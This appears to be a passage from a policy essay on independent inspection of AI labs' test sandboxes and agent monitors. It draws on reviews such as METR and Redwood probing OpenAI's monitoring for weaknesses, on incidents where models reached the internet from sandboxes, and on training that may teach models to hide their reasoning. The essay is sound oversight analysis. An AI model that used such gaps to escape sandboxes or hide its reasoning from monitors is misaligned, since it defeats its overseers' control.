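A few reviews in 2026 were not prompted by a particular incident. For three weeks from 21 July, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. They had access to the system's code and found several weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not verified the fixes.

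Other reviews resemble audits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Independent evaluators expect different terms in future, because in October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

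Redactions can still remove a lot of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a high-access study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A report on sandboxes should need fewer such redactions, because a list of open paths would hardly help a rival train a better model. The list might help an attacker, but only until someone closed the paths.

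| Review | Kind | Who controlled what became public | Did it examine sandbox network settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | Investigation | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions | No, safeguards were out of scope |
| METR on Anthropic's four incidents | Investigation | Nothing published yet | Unknown |
| METR on AISI's incident | Planned investigation | Nothing published yet | Unknown |
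| PM&C on the Services Australia incident | Investigation | The Australian government | No |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | One-off inspection of a safeguard | The full 61-page report went to OpenAI's staff | No, it tested the monitors |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic's risk report | Periodic review | METR, but Anthropic had a veto | No |
| METR on AI research at Anthropic | Periodic review | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | No |

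*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law signed in July that requires large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law probably won't apply directly to a supplier like Irregular, because the duty falls on large developers, and it can't apply to a British government institute. Auditors need a rule to check against, so whether they look at a developer's own sandboxes may depend on what its safety framework says about them. If the framework covers only released models, the developer could then pass the audit without anyone testing its sandboxes.

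### What outsiders added in two older cases

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts under the US Department of Homeland Security, examined the case in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had publicly suggested that the key leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. The board found that Microsoft had no evidence that this file contained the key. Microsoft knew by November 2023 that its account was inaccurate but corrected it only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

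The board also learned that Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand in 2021, because the procedure had contributed to a large outage, and had not yet automated the process. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have been retired years earlier. Microsoft's response to the outage created a risk that nobody noticed, and a postmortem of the outage alone would probably have missed it. After the report, Microsoft accepted responsibility before Congress and tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

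The board did this without the power to demand evidence, and its members had no protection from dismissal. In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board, which was then investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

On 8 July 2022, a configuration error took down the network of Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, for about a day, and more than 12 million customers lost service. Within weeks, Rogers told the regulator that a change had deleted a routing filter. The immediate cause was therefore already known when the regulator commissioned the consultancy Xona Partners to write *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024).

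According to Xona, the change received so little scrutiny because Rogers' risk-scoring algorithm had rated it low risk, even though engineers normally test such changes in a laboratory first. The change was the sixth of seven phases in an upgrade that Rogers had at first rated high risk, and the algorithm lowered the rating as the earlier phases succeeded. NASA's confidence in its damaged seals grew in a similar way. Xona also found that the central routers had no protection against overload. It judged Rogers' repairs satisfactory, including a separate network for engineers to use when the main one fails.

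In both cases the outsiders contributed most by explaining decisions, which METR's terms at OpenAI excluded. But the board's report took almost ten months and Xona's two years, while METR published about six weeks after the attack. AI developers release new models every few months. They might still learn something about their decisions from a two-year investigation, but its advice on particular settings would be out of date.

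### Shared suppliers and shared reviewers

A single error at Irregular probably reached both Anthropic and OpenAI, and this affects where an inspector should look. Suppose that a tester has 200 environments, four of them are open because of unrelated mistakes, and an inspector picks 20 at random. The chance of picking at least one of the four is:

1 − (180 × 179 × 178 × 177) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 35%

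If a faulty template has left all 200 test environments open, an inspector will find the fault in the first one checked. Spot checks are therefore much better at finding shared mistakes than isolated ones, which they will often miss. An inspector with only a few days would do best to spend them at a supplier with several large customers.

The inspector would then need to be free to warn all those customers. Irregular told OpenAI about its case two days after hearing from Anthropic, which was quick, but the damage was already done. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that Anthropic's September assessment doesn't name the partner that built the environments, although its July post had pointed to Irregular. A confidentiality clause that kept an inspector from naming a supplier would remove much of the benefit of inspection.

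A reviewer used by several organisations can also be a shared weakness. METR has investigated OpenAI, agreed to investigate Anthropic, planned to review AISI, and now has a place inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its published work on these incidents is mostly about how models behave. If METR tends to overlook some kind of open path, it will probably do so at every organisation it reviews. It would be safer for a different organisation that specialises in networks to inspect the sandboxes.

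Experience in testing other people's systems does not guarantee safe tests either. AISI's job is to evaluate models, yet it still had an incident. The incident report cites AISI's own sandboxing guidelines, which recommend fitting each sandbox to the design of the test.

A certificate could also make matters worse by giving customers less reason to run their own tests. Anthropic trusted that Irregular's environment was what both companies thought it was, and would have had even less reason to test the connection itself if an inspector had certified the environment. Inspectors should therefore give customers the actual results of their probes, with the date and the version of the environment, so that customers can repeat the probes.

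### Anthropic's freeze on training environments

The best evidence of what a thorough review of environments finds comes from inside Anthropic. By spring 2026, the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. It also discovered that several misconfigurations had caused some training runs to reward or penalise a model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its thinking.

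In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its active training environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every environment had to meet, while each environment's owners tested and repaired it. The review flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems including misconfigurations, broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. Anthropic put these back only after fixing them, and each one had to be certified again before it could enter another training run.

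Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flagged environments had wrong settings, so the 10 percent is not a rate of misconfiguration or of open networks. But the company had been building tools to catch such problems for several generations of models, and it still flagged this many environments when it paused to review them. That is a strong argument for pausing, and it suggests that a review done during normal production, while new environments keep arriving, will miss a good deal.

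Even this review missed some faults, because reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the automated monitors' warnings. Outside reviewers might not have done better, since they would know the environments less well and face just as many warnings. But they could re-examine a sample of the dismissed warnings, which the original reviewers have little reason to do.

The review's limited scope was a more serious problem. Anthropic acknowledges that its work that spring missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In April, around the time Anthropic was setting its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, one of its models reached the internet from Irregular's environment. Even a careful outside reviewer would have missed this internet connection if they had worked from Anthropic's list of environments to check.

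### Why a yearly audit is too slow

Even an audit that covers the right environments may come too late. Suppose that a path opens at a random moment, that reviews take place at regular intervals of length *T*, and that each has a probability *d* of finding the path. The average time until someone finds it is:

*T* × (1/*d* − 1/2)

A yearly audit that finds 80 percent of open paths would take nine months on average to find a given one. A daily automatic check with the same success rate would take 18 hours. The formula assumes that the next check may well find a path the last one missed. If the check can't detect a certain kind of path, repeating it doesn't help, and a slower human review may be the only way to find it.

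Most test machines would also be created and deleted between two yearly audits. An auditor could still examine the templates and the procedure for changing them, which last longer. But following a good procedure doesn't guarantee correct settings, and Capital One's compliance requirements did not prevent its breach.

### What a useful review would check

A review that worked fast enough would have to leave the frequent checks to programs and save people's time for the questions a program can't answer:

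- **Before every run**, a program tries to get out of the sandbox and sends the result to the reviewer as well as to the tester.
- **Whenever the template, the supplier or the model changes**, the reviewer asks each organisation separately what the agent should be able to reach, and compares the answers with the settings. The reviewer also questions each exception, such as a package proxy.
- **Every few months, without warning**, the reviewer picks environments from network logs or cloud bills, re-examines some dismissed alarms, and tries the control that stops a run.
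- **After an incident**, the reviewer sees the history of changes, the alerts and the staff's decisions, as well as the transcripts, and agrees to any repair before testing resumes.

The separate questions would have had a good chance of exposing the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. At AISI, the arrival of a newer model would have prompted someone to question the open network. OpenAI is the hardest case because a reviewer might have objected to reconnecting the package proxy in July, but might just as easily have believed, as OpenAI's staff did, that the known weaknesses were gone.

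The reviewer should be able to block a run but not force one through, like the sailor on an aircraft carrier who can only call off a landing. If a test has to be finished in two or three days, a mistaken block could make it miss the deadline, so a senior executive might need the power to overrule the reviewer. The executive should have to put the decision in writing and send a copy to every other customer that uses the same environment. That would discourage routine overrides without letting one cautious reviewer hold up all testing.

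Developers could give reviewers this power over outside testers without waiting for a law. A tester needs an access key to run a developer's model, so the developer could issue a key for each round of tests only after the reviewer has received a clean probe result. This would cost little, and the reviewer would not need to see any secret about the model.

It is less clear who could impose the same rule on the developers. In July, Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to search their records as it had, but none of them had to. In Britain, AISI would be a natural candidate, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power even to make companies share their models. Because it depends on their goodwill, it would be poorly placed to stop their tests. A legislature could instead require developers to keep an outside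 reviewer with the power to block a run, and let them choose from several qualified organisations. The law would also have to prevent the company or the government from dismissing the reviewer during an investigation.
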